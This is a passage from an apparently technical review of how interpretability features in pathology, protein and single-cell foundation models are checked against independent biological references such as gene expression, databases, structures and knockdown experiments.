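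Pooling squares from different sections can raise scores. Suppose two sections are the same size, and one has more of a certain cell type and higher average activity of a feature. If the section averages differ by twice the standard deviation within each section, for both the cell type and the feature, the pooled correlation is 0.5 even when the feature is unrelated to where the cells are within either section. CHIEF's match to pancreatic hormone cells had a pooled correlation of 0.30 on average, but the correlation was −0.27 on one pancreatic section that Vilars and colleagues illustrate.

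Models trained to predict gene activity from stained images have a related problem. In *Is H&E Image-to-Spatial Transcriptomics Simpler Than It Looks?*, Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2026) found that differences in average activity between genes explain much of the apparent performance. Variation within a slide is harder to predict.

Slides can also differ for technical reasons. In *EXPOSE*, Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on paired images of the same prostate samples, produced under two protocols. Some features distinguished the protocols, and these were only partly separate from the features that carried medical information. If one laboratory supplied most of the sections containing a certain cell type, a feature that responds to that laboratory's slides could correlate with the expression of that cell type's genes. Paired images can reveal such a feature because its activity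 changes between images of the same tissue.

### Pathologists' names and gene readings

Before measurements like these were available, researchers usually relied on a pathologist's opinion to check a feature. Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues used both in *Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models*. They trained an SAE on more than 120 million image squares from 32 types of cancer, and two pathologists named its features from the squares that activated them most. For subtler features, the pathologists also viewed artificial images in which a generator had gradually increased one feature. These images help explain a feature, but they are not an independent measurement, because the generator learned to produce them from the same model's activations.

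The researchers then correlated the features with gene activity. The pathologists had linked one feature to cancerous epithelial cells, the type that lines organs and glands. That feature correlated most strongly with PIGR, a gene active in epithelial tissue, at 0.49 across 18,582 measured spots from four patients. It also correlated with other epithelial markers. This supports the pathologists' label, though less strongly than if the researchers had named PIGR in advance. BioScore fixes each identity's markers before looking for a matching feature, so its matches are less open to interpretation after the fact.

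A second example is harder to interpret. The pathologists described a feature in lung cancer as "hobnailing", in which tumour cells bulge into the space inside a gland. The genes that correlated with it were mostly related to the immune system, with CXCR4 the strongest at 0.45. This suggests that the label is incomplete, but it cannot refute the label, because hobnailing is a shape and has no agreed marker gene. Increasing the feature in the artificial images also added surrounding tissue, which supports this interpretation.

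Pathologists can identify shapes, dead tissue and slide damage, which may have no marker gene. Gene expression measurements can distinguish cell types that look alike and make it practical to test thousands of features. When a label names a cell type, these measurements test it better than a pathologist's judgment does, if the panel includes the right genes.

### Attention maps in brain tumours

In *Do Foundation Models See Biology?*, Srikanthan, Jamzad and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of reference to check where models get their information. They trained models to predict genetic alterations in glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer, from slides of 171 patients. These models give each square of a slide a weight, called attention, and base their prediction on the weighted sum of all the squares. A map of the weights shows which parts of the tissue contributed most.

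The researchers applied the models to 18 other tumour samples in which an assay called Visium had measured gene activity at about 69,000 spots. In each sample, they compared the 10% of spots with the most attention to the 10% with the least, using 87 gene signatures, which were either single genes or sets of genes that work together. They measured the differences using Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

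| Type of signature | Number | Mean effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Biological pathways | 13 | 0.329 |
| Tumour subtypes | 4 | 0.295 |
| Glioblastoma gene programmes | 14 | 0.194 |
| General cell types | 12 | 0.068 |
| Single genes | 44 | 0.055 |

Even the largest of these effects is modest. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a random high-attention spot scores above a random low-attention spot about 59% of the time for an average pathway and 52% for an average gene. Most of the pathway results were statistically significant, but the test treated neighbouring spots as independent, which overstates the evidence.

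Srikanthan and colleagues conclude that attention follows coordinated programmes of many genes more than it follows individual genes. Measurement noise could produce much of the same pattern, because averaging over many genes reduces noise. If only 3% of the variation in a single gene's reading reflected a programme it shares with 99 others, and the rest were independent noise, about 76% of the variation in their average would reflect the programme. The same underlying difference would then look five times as large for the set as for one gene. Noise is probably not the whole explanation, because the cell-type signatures also combine genes and their average effect was still low. Among those signatures, attention clearly favoured tumour cells, with an effect of 0.224, over T cells, with an effect of almost zero.

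The study also casts doubt on judging these maps by eye, since a map with large, tidy regions may look more convincing but have a weaker connection with the genes. The smoothest maps came from ResNet50, an older model trained on ordinary photographs. It scored 0.595 on a standard measure of smoothness, compared with an average of 0.464 for five pathology models, but its average effect for pathways was only 0.161, compared with 0.363 for the pathology models. CONCH, one of the pathology models, had the least smooth maps and an effect of 0.403.

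### Whether visible tissue structure explains the agreement

A tumour usually looks different from the tissue around it, and thousands of its genes differ in activity. Any feature that responds to the general appearance of a tumour will therefore correlate with many genes, whatever its label. Srikanthan and colleagues acknowledge that these general differences could explain their results. The alteration a model was trained to predict accounted for little of the variation in their results, which suggests that attention mostly marked active tumour tissue in general.

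BioScore's ordinary-image models help show where this explanation is plausible. They tracked B cells, T cells and ovarian cancer about as well as the pathology models did, so features learned without specialist training are enough for these matches. B cells often gather in dense clusters that also contain certain T cells, and a feature for the texture of these clusters would match the B-cell map. The explanation is less plausible for pancreatic hormone cells, which the ordinary-image models could hardly track. These cells form small islands in the pancreas, and a feature that recognizes the islands would be correctly labeled as a hormone-cell feature.

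How well image features predict gene expression can also depend on the size of the area measured. In *Predicting Single-Cell Spatial Gene Expression from H&E using Pathology Foundation Models*, Tsang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a linear probe to predict the activity of about 5,000 genes in colon tissue. The average correlation was 0.375 for areas 55 micrometres wide, which contain several cells, but only 0.065 for single cells.

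Part of the drop comes from noise, because single-cell readings contain few transcripts. Noise can't explain all of it, because Tsang and colleagues raised the single-cell figure to 0.174 on the same type of data by adapting the model and the way they read its activations. The original activations, read in the usual way, described regions better than individual cells. In another test, predictions were about 16% worse when the image was cropped to one cell than when it included the cell's surroundings, so some of the information about a cell's genes came from the tissue around it.

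For a typical match in BioScore, the evidence supports a label such as "regions rich in plasma cells" better than "plasma cells". To justify the narrower label, researchers would need to compare squares with similar surroundings.

A model's reliance on surrounding structure can matter in the clinic. The University of Warwick reports that models predicting molecular markers of cancer from stained slides were just over 80% accurate on some tasks, compared with about 75% for tumour grade alone, which pathologists already assess. The models were substantially less accurate when researchers tested them within narrower groups of patients, such as those with high-grade breast cancer.

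### Agreement and use

A high BioScore does not show that any diagnosis depends on the matched feature. Attention weights come closer to measuring what the model uses, because they directly control how much each square contributes to the prediction, but they do not show which property of the square mattered.

Kim and colleagues used ablation to test whether a classifier relies on particular SAE features. The classifier detects breast cancer in lymph nodes from the image model's activations. Switching off the five features that contributed most to its decisions changed the result from "tumour" to "normal" in more than 80% of the images it had called tumours. The feature linked to epithelial cells and PIGR contributed the most, so there is evidence for both its label and its use by the classifier. However, the researchers switched off all five features together, so the effect of this one alone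 is uncertain.

They also trained a classifier on images in which folds in the tissue appeared mainly on normal samples. It detected 99% of tumours in similar images, but only 61% when the folds appeared on tumours instead. Switching off the features labelled as folds raised the second figure to 95% without retraining. Gene readings would have helped little in labelling these features, since a fold is not a type of cell, but a fold is easy to see on the slide.

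## Protein-model features checked against databases and structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids, often several hundred long, that usually folds into a particular shape. There are 20 common amino acids, so biologists can write a protein as a string of letters. A protein language model learns from millions of these strings by predicting amino acids that the training software has hidden, typically about 15% of each string. ESM-2, a widely used model of this kind, trained on sequences alone. It received no information about what any protein does or what shape it has, so databases of function, three-dimensional structures and laboratory tests can all serve as references for its features. They differ in how far they depend on the sequences that the model learned from:

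| Reference | Where it comes from | What it can share with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Database of functions | Experiments, and inference from similar sequences | Mistakes about proteins that look alike but work differently |
| Predicted structure | Another model that works from sequences | Evolutionary patterns learned from related proteins |
| Experimental structure | X-rays or electron microscopes | Little, but it exists for far fewer proteins |
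| Laboratory assay | Physical tests of the protein | Little, unless the model also trained on such tests |

### Features matched to database entries

*InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) compared ESM-2's features with Swiss-Prot, a database whose human-reviewed entries record the positions of binding sites, domains (sections of a protein that fold as a unit) and other concepts. Simon and Zou trained an SAE with 10,240 features on each of the six layers of the smallest version of ESM-2. Each layer gives 320 numbers per amino acid. *Nature Methods* published a version of the work in 2025.

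They scored every feature against 433 Swiss-Prot concepts using precision and recall. Precision is the share of the feature's active amino acids that lie inside the concept, and recall is the share of the concept that the feature finds. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A feature counted as matching a concept only if the pair scored above 0.5 on 25,000 proteins and again on another 25,000. The second test helps rule out chance matches, because each layer has more than four million pairs of features and concepts. However, both sets came from one random sample, so a protein in one could have close relatives in the other.

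When measuring recall, Simon and Zou counted a protein domain as found if a feature was active anywhere inside it, rather than counting each amino acid separately, as is usual. One of their features is active on just two amino acids in each tyrosine recombinase domain, a section of a DNA-cutting enzyme that is hundreds of amino acids long. Its precision is perfect, but counting by amino acid gives it a recall of 0.011 and an F1 of about 0.02. Counting by domain raises both scores to 1.

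This rule avoids penalizing features for being narrow, but it also accepts labels that fit poorly. A feature that is active somewhere in every domain passes if slightly more than a third of its active amino acids lie inside a domain. Three features matched the barrel-shaped part of one family of bacterial receptors, with F1 scores of 0.998, 0.793 and 0.611. The first was specific to those receptors, but the other two were also active on other barrel-shaped proteins, so "protein barrels" would be a better label for them.

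In the best layer, 2,548 SAE features matched a concept, compared with at most 46 of the model's own units. Much of this gap arises because the SAE has far more features than the model has units; the matches make up 25% of the features and 14% of the units. The SAE features also matched more concepts, 143 compared with 15 for the units.

A control with shuffled weights gives better evidence that the matches depend on what ESM-2 learned. Simon and Zou shuffled the values within each of the model's weight matrices and trained new SAEs on the result. None of the new features matched a biological concept, although hundreds responded to a single type of amino acid. Heap and colleagues found similar features in randomized language models, where features responded to single words and their labels still scored well. Swiss-Prot concepts are harder to match with such simple features because few of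 them depend on a single type of amino acid.

Swiss-Prot concepts covered fewer than 20% of the features across layers. For a sample of 1,200 features, Simon and Zou had the language model Claude write descriptions and use them to predict how active each feature would be on other proteins. The median correlation between predicted and true activity was 0.72. Claude received Swiss-Prot information both when it wrote the descriptions and when it made the predictions, so this result is not independent of the database. Researchers have since labelled whole dictionaries in a similar way. According to *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026), GPT-5 described all 16,384 features of an SAE on a newer protein model.

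Simon and Zou also tested whether a few features affect ESM-2's predictions. In collagen-like proteins, the amino acid glycine appears at every third position, and three features follow this pattern. Increasing them at one glycine made the model more likely to predict another glycine three positions later. Features that follow glycine in general affected only the position where the researchers changed them.

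### A false alarm that exposed a missing entry

One feature in *InterPLM* is active on a single amino acid in the Nudix box, a short sequence pattern found in a family of enzymes. All but one of the proteins on which it was highly active had a Nudix label in Swiss-Prot. The exception counted as a false positive under the scoring rule, but its sequence around the active position closely resembled the labelled Nudix boxes, and Simon and Zou found a Nudix motif listed for it in a second database, InterPro. The label was very probably missing from Swiss-Prot.

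InterPro confirms only that the motif occurs somewhere in the protein, so the evidence for its exact position still comes from the feature and the similar sequence. InterPro finds motifs largely by comparing a protein's sequence with patterns from known examples. A match is therefore good evidence that the sequence contains a Nudix box, which is all the label means, but much weaker evidence that the protein works as a Nudix enzyme.

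Like other errors in a reference, gaps of this kind lower the scores of good features. But checking a second database only when the feature and Swiss-Prot disagree would bias the correction in the feature's favour. Each missing entry found this way raises the feature's score, while errors that the feature and Swiss-Prot share go unchecked. A fair correction would also include checking a random sample of the cases where they agree.

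### Annotations copied between similar proteins

Swiss-Prot curators base some annotations on experiments on the protein itself and infer others from its similarity to a studied protein or from a known sequence pattern. Suppose a laboratory identifies a binding site in one enzyme, and curators add the same site to 50 relatives with similar sequences. A feature that follows the sequence pattern will then match 51 entries, although only one experiment supports them. If one of the relatives no longer binds because of a change elsewhere in the chain, the feature and the database will both wrongly indicate a working binding site.

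Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) found that ESM-2 represents proteins with both generic features and features specific to one protein family. A family-specific feature is especially hard to check against copied annotations, because it will match any annotation the whole family shares, regardless of which family property it responds to.

*RumiFold* (Lu, Bau and Jin, 2026) gives some idea of how closely database descriptions follow similarity between proteins. Lu, Bau and Jin trained a language model, also called RumiFold, to predict protein structures and answer questions about function. On a set of questions with answers derived from Swiss-Prot, the model scored 66.2 out of 100 for wording shared with those answers. Copying the answer for the nearest protein in the training data scored 67.3, and a fixed template scored 40.7. For proteins less than 30% identical to any in the training data,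 copying scored 42.5 and the template 38.8.

These figures show that a model can reproduce much of the database by finding related proteins. They don't show how many annotations curators copied, because similar proteins often do have similar functions. Simon and Zou's scores pool all types of evidence, but Swiss-Prot records the type of evidence behind its annotations, so researchers could score features on experimental annotations alone, using protein families that weren't used to choose the features.

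### Predicting features from the shape of the protein

A protein's shape can be used to check features without depending on a curator's choice of labels. In *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026) tested whether shape predicts where ESM-2's features are active. They used the same small version of ESM-2 as *InterPLM* and SAEs of the same size, and sampled proteins so that large families of near-identical sequences could not dominate.

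For each amino acid, the researchers took a surrounding stretch of 21 amino acids and calculated 44 descriptors. Most of these describe the chain's backbone, including how sharply it bends and twists and how many distant parts of the chain lie close by. For each feature, a classifier made of small decision trees used the descriptors to predict which amino acids the feature was active on.

Setlur and colleagues tested significance by shuffling the active positions within each protein 100 times and comparing the real score with the shuffled ones. After they controlled the false discovery rate, 93% of layer 4 features were significantly associated with the descriptors.

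Far fewer features were easy to predict. The researchers measured this with PR-AUC, which is roughly the classifier's precision averaged over strict and lenient thresholds. A typical feature is active on about 1% of amino acids, so random guessing scores about 0.01. A classifier scoring 0.05 would be five times better than chance, which would be highly significant with enough data, but the feature would be inactive on about 19 of every 20 amino acids it flagged. Of the significant features in layer 4, 82% scored below 0.3 and only 6% scored above 0.6. In layers 2 and 6, fewer than 2% scored above 0.6.

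The significance test is also fairly easy to pass. Neighbouring amino acids have overlapping windows, so their descriptors are similar, and a feature is often active on several neighbours at once. Shuffling breaks up these runs, which can make the real arrangement look more unusual than it is. With only 100 shuffles, the p-value can't fall below about 0.01, however strong the association.

In the same procedure, 79% of layer-4 features were significantly associated with position along the chain and 78% with short sequence patterns. Only 93.5% of features had any significant association, so nearly all the features associated with position must also have been associated with shape. A significant association is therefore little help in choosing between the labels "near the end of the chain" and "tight bend".

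The descriptors are more useful for separating features that have the same database label. In layer 4, four features received the InterPro label "Histidine kinase/HSP90-like ATPase domain", but in an example protein they were active on different parts of the domain. The classifier predicted each well, with PR-AUC above 0.65, and relied on different descriptors. By this criterion, Setlur and colleagues could distinguish about 78% of the layer-4 features that shared a label. McCann found the same kind of duplication in language models, among labels such as "plural nouns", but had no equivalent measurement to separate the features.

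### How independent the shapes are

Five of the 44 descriptors measure the proportions of certain groups of amino acids in the window, such as charged ones, rather than shape. ESM-2 receives this information directly, so a feature that responds to runs of charged amino acids could be mistaken for a geometric one. Setlur and colleagues report that the classifiers with PR-AUC above 0.3 relied mostly on the backbone descriptors, so this probably doesn't explain those classifiers' better results. Refitting the classifiers without the five descriptors would test this more directly.

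A harder problem is that sequence largely determines shape. If one sequence pattern nearly always folds into a tight bend, a feature for the pattern and a feature for the bend will be active in the same places. To tell them apart, researchers would need the equivalent of Pohl and colleagues' ripe green apples: unrelated sequences that fold into the same bend, or similar sequences that fold differently.

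The structures were predictions from AlphaFold, a model that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence and the sequences of related proteins. AlphaFold was trained on experimentally determined structures, so it adds information that ESM-2's training data lacked. But both models rely on evolutionary patterns in related sequences, so they may make the same error where those patterns are misleading.

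Setlur and colleagues acknowledge this possible circularity and repeated the analysis for seven proteins with experimental structures. The PR-AUC values changed by at most 0.031, which is reassuring about those proteins. But for five of the seven, the AlphaFold and experimental structures differed by less than half an ångström on average, much less than the length of a chemical bond, so the results could hardly have changed. Proteins that AlphaFold gets wrong would be the most informative cases. Only one of the seven had a large discrepancy, about 5 ångströms, and the descriptors predicted the feature poorly with either structure.

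The researchers also ablated features to see whether ESM-2 uses them. ESM-2 can predict which parts of a protein chain touch, and ablating 200 features across 947 proteins shifted these predictions in the expected direction for many of them, more than ablating control features did. The experiment measures changes in the model's own predictions, so its evidence of use does not depend on whether AlphaFold is right.

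### Measurements from the laboratory

Laboratory assays avoid both copied annotations and predicted structures. Murakami, Hashidate and Matsunaga (2026), in *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction*, compared features with the melting temperatures of nanobodies, small antibody fragments that unfold when heated. They fine-tuned ESM-2 on 522 nanobodies with known melting temperatures, then trained an SAE on the resulting model. On 147 held-out nanobodies, the feature with the most positive weight in a linear predictor rose with melting temperature, and the feature with the most negative weight fell.

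The thermal measurements are independent of any database, but this model had already been trained on measurements of the same kind, so a systematic error in the assay could have shaped the features and then appeared to confirm them. The original ESM-2 had no such training, and its corresponding features showed no clear correlation with melting temperature. A linear predictor using all of the original model's activations still ranked the nanobodies fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.695, compared with 0.780 after the extra training. The information was apparently already present before that training, but spread over many features.

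Melting temperatures also cannot confirm the more detailed labels. The top feature was most active on an amino acid at a position known to help nanobodies stay stable without the partner chain of an ordinary antibody. The correlation supports the label "associated with stability", but other differences between the nanobodies might explain it. To test particular positions, Murakami and colleagues calculated the effects of nine mutations with a physical simulation. The simulated and predicted effects had the same direction in eight cases, but their sizes often differed. In one nanobody, the features predicted a larger benefit from a mutation at position 42 than at position 41, while the simulation strongly favoured position 41. The simulation is also a computed reference, and it starts from AlphaFold structures.

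Hou, Liu and Shen (2025), in *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, compared features from a larger version of ESM-2 with laboratory results not used in its training. They first tested the features against 270 short, experimentally verified motifs. For each motif, the best of 40,960 features distinguished the motif's amino acids from others, with a median AUROC of 0.88 across motifs, but they chose and scored the features on the same data. One feature matched 17 different motifs, all at the end of the chain. It evidently responds to something that many end-of-chain motifs share, so naming it after any one of the 17 would have been too narrow, even though the label would have looked well supported.

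They then used 177 data sets from deep mutational scanning, in which laboratories replace amino acids one at a time and measure how well the protein still works. For each data set, they correlated every feature's activity with the average harm from mutations at each position. The best feature had a median rank correlation of 0.41. Standard conservation scores, which measure how little a position varies between related proteins, did as well or better. A feature that appears to mark the positions needed for binding may therefore only mark conserved positions. This confounder remains even though the laboratory data have independent errors.

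In a further test, Hou and colleagues used 285 of 412 domains with measured folding stability to select 1,404 features, and kept the other 127 for testing. The test domains were less than 30% identical to those used for selection. Predictions based on the selected features alone had a median rank correlation of 0.61 with the measured effects of mutations in the test domains. The unmodified model had a median correlation of 0.43 across all 412 domains. This is good evidence that the selected features as a group carry information about stability, but it does not show that any one of them should be labeled a stability feature.

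*InterPLM* used Swiss-Prot for both its labels and its test. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* took its labels from database annotations, such as "ATP binding site", but tested them against mutational scanning data not used in training. Mutations that reduced a labelled feature's activity at more positions caused a greater loss of protein function in the laboratory. In five assays of kinases, enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other molecules, the reductions were concentrated in a region already known to matter for the enzymes' activity. However, harmful mutations may reduce the activity of many features, so the result would support the labels more strongly if unlabelled features with similar activity predicted the loss of function less well.

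A reference can also be kept separate by using a discovery that was not in the model's training data. Lu and colleagues tried this with the human protein TMEM68. Experiments in 2023 showed that it makes a type of fat and stops doing so when a single amino acid, His130, is changed. The researchers excluded TMEM68 and proteins at least 30% identical to it from RumiFold's training on functional sites. A later training set still contained a close relative, but without any label for its function or active site. When RumiFold generated the protein's function, 11% of its attention went to His130, about five times as much as to any other amino acid. Removing the information stored for that position lowered the model's probability of catalytic activity from 0.85 to 0.65, while removing it for any of 24 control positions made no noticeable difference.

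Lu and colleagues chose this case, and they point out that a comparison with related enzymes would also have suggested His130. Across 369 other enzymes, attention distinguished known active sites from other positions only about as well as a simple measure of how deeply each amino acid is buried in the protein.

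## Gene-expression features checked against gene knockdown

Most cells in the body carry the same genes and differ mainly in which of them are active. Single-cell RNA sequencing measures this activity by counting the RNA copies of each gene in one cell at a time. The models Geneformer and scGPT each learned from such counts in roughly 30 million human cells. Biologists can turn down one gene in living cells and measure how the activity of the others changes, which gives a reference for checking labels about which genes control which.

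Geneformer receives each cell as a list of genes, ranked by activity relative to their usual level. scGPT receives up to 1,200 genes together with their measured activity. *Single-Cell Whole-Transcriptome Detection Expands the Observable RNA Space for AI Virtual-Cell Models* describes how both learn by predicting genes or values hidden during training. Neither receives information about which genes control others.

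Much of that control comes from transcription factors, proteins that bind to DNA near other genes and raise or lower the activity of those genes. The genes that a transcription factor controls are its targets. To test whether a factor controls a gene, researchers can use CRISPR interference, in which a short guide molecule leads a disabled DNA-cutting enzyme to the gene that codes for the factor. The enzyme sits on the DNA and blocks the cell from copying the gene into RNA. This is called a knockdown. The cell then makes less of the factor, and the activity of its targets should change.

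### From gene sets to knockdowns

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, trained TopK SAEs on every layer of both models and catalogued 82,525 features in Geneformer and 24,527 in scGPT. The Geneformer SAEs learned from 2,000 unmodified K562 cells, a leukaemia line common in laboratories. Kendiukhov then ran a series of increasingly demanding tests:

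| Test | Geneformer | scGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Features whose top genes match a known gene set | 52.4% | 31.0% |
| Effect of ablation on the label's own genes, relative to other genes (median) | 2.36 | 0.98 |
| Knockdowns that change at least one feature | 92 of 100 | Not tested |
| Transcription factors whose knockdown changes features that match their known targets | 3 of 48 | Not tested |

For the gene-set test, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes on which each feature was most active and looked for an unusually large overlap with gene sets in five databases. One feature was most active on MKI67, TOP2A, CDK1 and other genes that are highly expressed in dividing cells, so it was labeled "mitosis". Claye, Marschall and colleagues (2025) separately studied scGPT and another model in *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-Cell RNA-seq Foundation Models*. They had an immunologist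 interpret SAE features and single units without knowing which were which. The SAE features were easier to interpret, but for nearly half of them, neither the immunologist nor an automatic comparison with gene sets gave a clear meaning.

The ablation test covered 50 Geneformer features with especially rich annotations. Removing a feature typically changed the model's output 2.36 times as much for genes in the feature's labelled set as for other genes. Part of this difference is expected, because removing a feature directly affects only the genes on which it is active, and Kendiukhov used those same genes to choose its label. Only 32 of the 4,608 features in a layer are active on any one gene in a cell. A stricter test would compare labelled genes with unlabelled ones on which the feature is equally active. The scGPT result is hard to interpret because Kendiukhov no longer had the original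 expression values and set them all to 1.

Kendiukhov took 100 gene knockdowns, including 48 of transcription factors, from a published screen of K562 cells. Geneformer processed 20 cells from each knockdown, and a layer-11 SAE converted its activations into features. On average, a knockdown changed 2.54 of about 4,600 features. For each transcription factor, Kendiukhov then checked whether the top genes of the changed features included more of the factor's targets than expected, using TRRUST, a database of experimentally supported links between transcription factors and genes. Only MAX, PHB2 and SRF passed, fewer than the 30% of factors (about 14) set as the criterion for success before the test.

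K562 cells all come from one cell line, so an SAE trained on them might lack features for regulation that varies between tissues. Kendiukhov therefore trained new SAEs on a mixture of K562, immune, kidney and lung cells. With the new layer-11 SAE, five factors passed, but none was among the original three. With the new SAEs for three other layers, the number of factors that passed was zero, four and one.

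### Genes that change together and genes that control each other

Another Geneformer feature, labeled "DNA replication and repair", is most active on RRM1, E2F1, MCM4, MCM6 and RAD51. All five genes tend to be active in cells that are copying their DNA. E2F1 codes for a transcription factor that helps switch on many replication genes, while MCM4 and MCM6 code for parts of the machinery that unwinds the DNA. In unmodified cells, these genes rise and fall in activity together, so a model can predict one from the others without any information about which is the regulator. A knockdown can distinguish the regulator from the other genes, because lowering E2F1 should directly affect its targets, while lowering MCM4 should not.

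The knockdown result therefore does not undermine most of the labels. A label such as "mitosis" or "DNA replication" means that a feature follows a group of genes that work together, and the gene-set test supports that. But in layer 11, Kendiukhov also found 112 matches between features and the target list of a particular transcription factor. Labeling such a feature "targets of SRF" would suggest that the model has learned what SRF controls, which the knockdown results do not support.

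They don't refute it either. The model's input was the measured activity of cells in which the knockdown had already happened, so it did not have to predict the knockdown's effect. Its features could match a factor's known targets only if those targets had changed noticeably in the 20 cells. The most useful control would be to run the same target test on the raw gene counts. If the known targets of most factors had hardly changed in the counts, we could learn little about Geneformer from the failure.

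### What could have hidden a real effect

The full screen has about 300 cells per knockdown, and using only 20 could easily hide a real effect. If each cell counts as one observation and the analysis corrects for testing thousands of features, it can reliably detect only changes of about 1.1 standard deviations or more with 20 cells, compared with about 0.3 with 300. *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) emphasizes that most of a cell's gene activity stays the same after a knockdown, so many real changes are probably small. Geneformer's ranked input also de-emphasizes absolute amounts, so a modest fall in a target gene's expression may barely change the input.

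Small samples can also produce false changes, so some of the 92 knockdowns that appeared to change a feature may not have done so. Kendiukhov compared feature activity gene by gene, but the roughly 2,000 genes in each cell are not independent, so ordinary differences between two groups of cells can look significant. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Features in Single-Cell Foundation Models* found that features in these models carry technical as well as biological signals, so differences in how laboratories processed the cells might also contribute. Treating 20 unmodified cells as a knockdown group would show how many features appear to change without a knockdown.

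The list of targets, TRRUST, could also have hidden a real effect. It contains only a fraction of the real links between transcription factors and their target genes, so a feature that correctly followed unlisted targets would fail the test. It also combines evidence from many cell types, so a listed target might not respond in K562 cells.

The multi-tissue result does not fully support Kendiukhov's conclusion that the limitation lies in Geneformer rather than in the SAE. Both SAEs had the same design and size, and retraining an SAE can produce different features. The original layer-11 SAE also left about 18% of the variation in the activations unexplained, and that remainder could contain weak information about regulation.

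Chance passes could not have hidden an effect, but they matter for interpreting the three successes. If each factor had a 5% chance of passing by accident, we would expect 2.4 of 48 to pass, and three or more would pass 43% of the time. Five or more would pass about 9% of the time, before allowing for the choice of the best of four layers. The true false-alarm rate could be higher or lower than 5%, because some factors changed several features and tests on short gene lists are often conservative. Random selections of three and five factors from the 48 would also have no overlap about 71% of the time. The results therefore give no good evidence that even the successful factors had specific effects.

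### Larger tests by the same researcher

A later study, *Causal circuit tracing reveals distinct computational architectures in single-cell foundation models* (Kendiukhov, 2026), used far more of the knockdown data. It mapped links between features by ablating a feature in one layer and recording which features in later layers changed. It then used the genes on which linked features were most active to predict which genes affect which others.

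The preprint of that study compared these predictions with knockdown data from a screen of 643,413 cells. For 36 of 599 genes (6.0%), the predicted targets included unusually many of the genes that responded to the knockdown. The test used a 5% threshold without correcting for multiple tests, so chance alone would produce about 30. The number of cells therefore probably does not fully explain the negative result, although this test also depended on SAE features.

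The preprint also reported that the predicted direction of change was correct 56.4% of the time, compared with an assumed chance rate of 50%. The published version corrected the chance rate, since about 85% of the predictions and between 53% and 59% of the measured changes were negative. If 59% of the changes were negative, unrelated predictions would match their direction 0.85 × 0.59 + 0.15 × 0.41, or about 56%, of the time. After the correction, the predictions beat chance by 0.03 percentage points in K562 cells and 0.35 points in RPE1, a line of retinal cells.

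The published version also replaced TRRUST with data from ChIP-seq, an experiment that finds where transcription factors bind to DNA. Predicted pairs of factors and targets appeared in this reference 2.06 times as often as expected, compared with 1.12 times for TRRUST. However, binding is weaker evidence of regulation than a knockdown. The ChIP-seq data link each factor to more than 8,000 genes on average, and many of these genes may not respond to it. Some of the agreement could also arise because genes active in K562 cells are more likely both to have factors bound nearby and to appear in the model's features.

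For pairs with ChIP-seq support, the predicted direction beat chance by 0.89 percentage points in K562 cells and 1.03 in RPE1 cells. Kendiukhov describes this as a weak but detectable signal of direct regulation. But with 3,545 and 5,009 pairs, the standard errors are about 0.8 and 0.7 percentage points even if every pair is independent, so neither result is clearly above chance.

The same study shows how much the choice of features can improve a model's apparent results. When Kendiukhov started from the features with the best annotations, 52.4% of the links joined features that shared a database term. With randomly chosen annotated features, the share was 21.5% in one run and 26.3% in another, compared with about 8.5% by chance. The ablation ratio of 2.36 also came from richly annotated features, so it may not be typical of the rest.

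### Evidence that the models contain some regulatory information

The clearest contrary result comes from attention, the weights that determine how much the model's representation of one gene draws on another. *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability* (Kendiukhov, 2026) tested whether Geneformer's attention could separate the TRRUST targets of nine transcription factors from other genes. The average AUROC was 0.65 in one late layer and 0.67 in another, and all nine factors scored above the chance level of 0.5. The model therefore has some information about known targets that the SAE test did not reveal.

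How much of this reflects regulation is uncertain. On K562 data, adjusting for the genes' general expression levels lowered the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.54, although in another analysis most of the signal remained after adjusting for how similarly two genes behave. In RPE1 cells, the AUROC averaged only 0.559 across 54 factors.

Attention also did not help predict which genes would respond to a knockdown. Simple properties of each gene, such as its average activity and how much that activity varies between cells, predicted the responses with an AUROC of 0.895. Adding attention changed the AUROC by −0.0004 across 559,720 pairs of genes. The method did detect regulatory links that Kendiukhov planted in simulated data, where adding information about pairs of genes raised the AUROC by at least 0.45.

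These two results can both be right, because a knockdown measures more than direct regulation. A cell may compensate for the loss of a transcription factor, so a real target hardly changes. Other genes respond through intermediate steps, and changes are easier to detect in highly active or variable genes. A knockdown is strong evidence that one gene affects another in those cells, but it is less reliable for checking whether the effect is direct.

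In *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models*, Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) avoided this uncertainty by simulating cells with 128 genes and a fully known regulatory network. They trained a version of scGPT on the unmodified cells, then combined it with a second model and trained both on simulated changes to single genes. To find what the combined model had learned, they traced how much each gene's predicted activity depended on the gene they had changed.

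The researchers compared the results with 999 rewired networks, in which every gene kept its number of regulators and targets but the links were different. The model's dependencies matched the true direct links only modestly better than the rewired ones. The changes in the simulated cells matched the true network much more closely, so the data contained regulatory information that the model had not fully learned.

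Rezaei Jafari and colleagues then imitated an incomplete database by revealing only which of the six most strongly changed genes were direct targets. The model's dependencies still matched these targets better than randomly chosen genes, but no better than targets from the rewired networks. The dependencies picked out genes that changed a lot without separating direct targets from the rest. A test that uses a partial list like TRRUST can therefore miss regulatory information that a complete list would reveal. A comparison with random genes can also make a model look as if it has learned regulation when it has only learned which genes tend to change.

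## Spike estimates checked against direct electrical recording

Neuroscience has a more direct reference measurement than gene knockdown. Neurons signal with spikes, electrical pulses that last about a millisecond, and methods that track many neurons at once must infer spikes from indirect signals. Researchers can check these estimates by placing an electrode against one of the neurons and recording its spikes directly.

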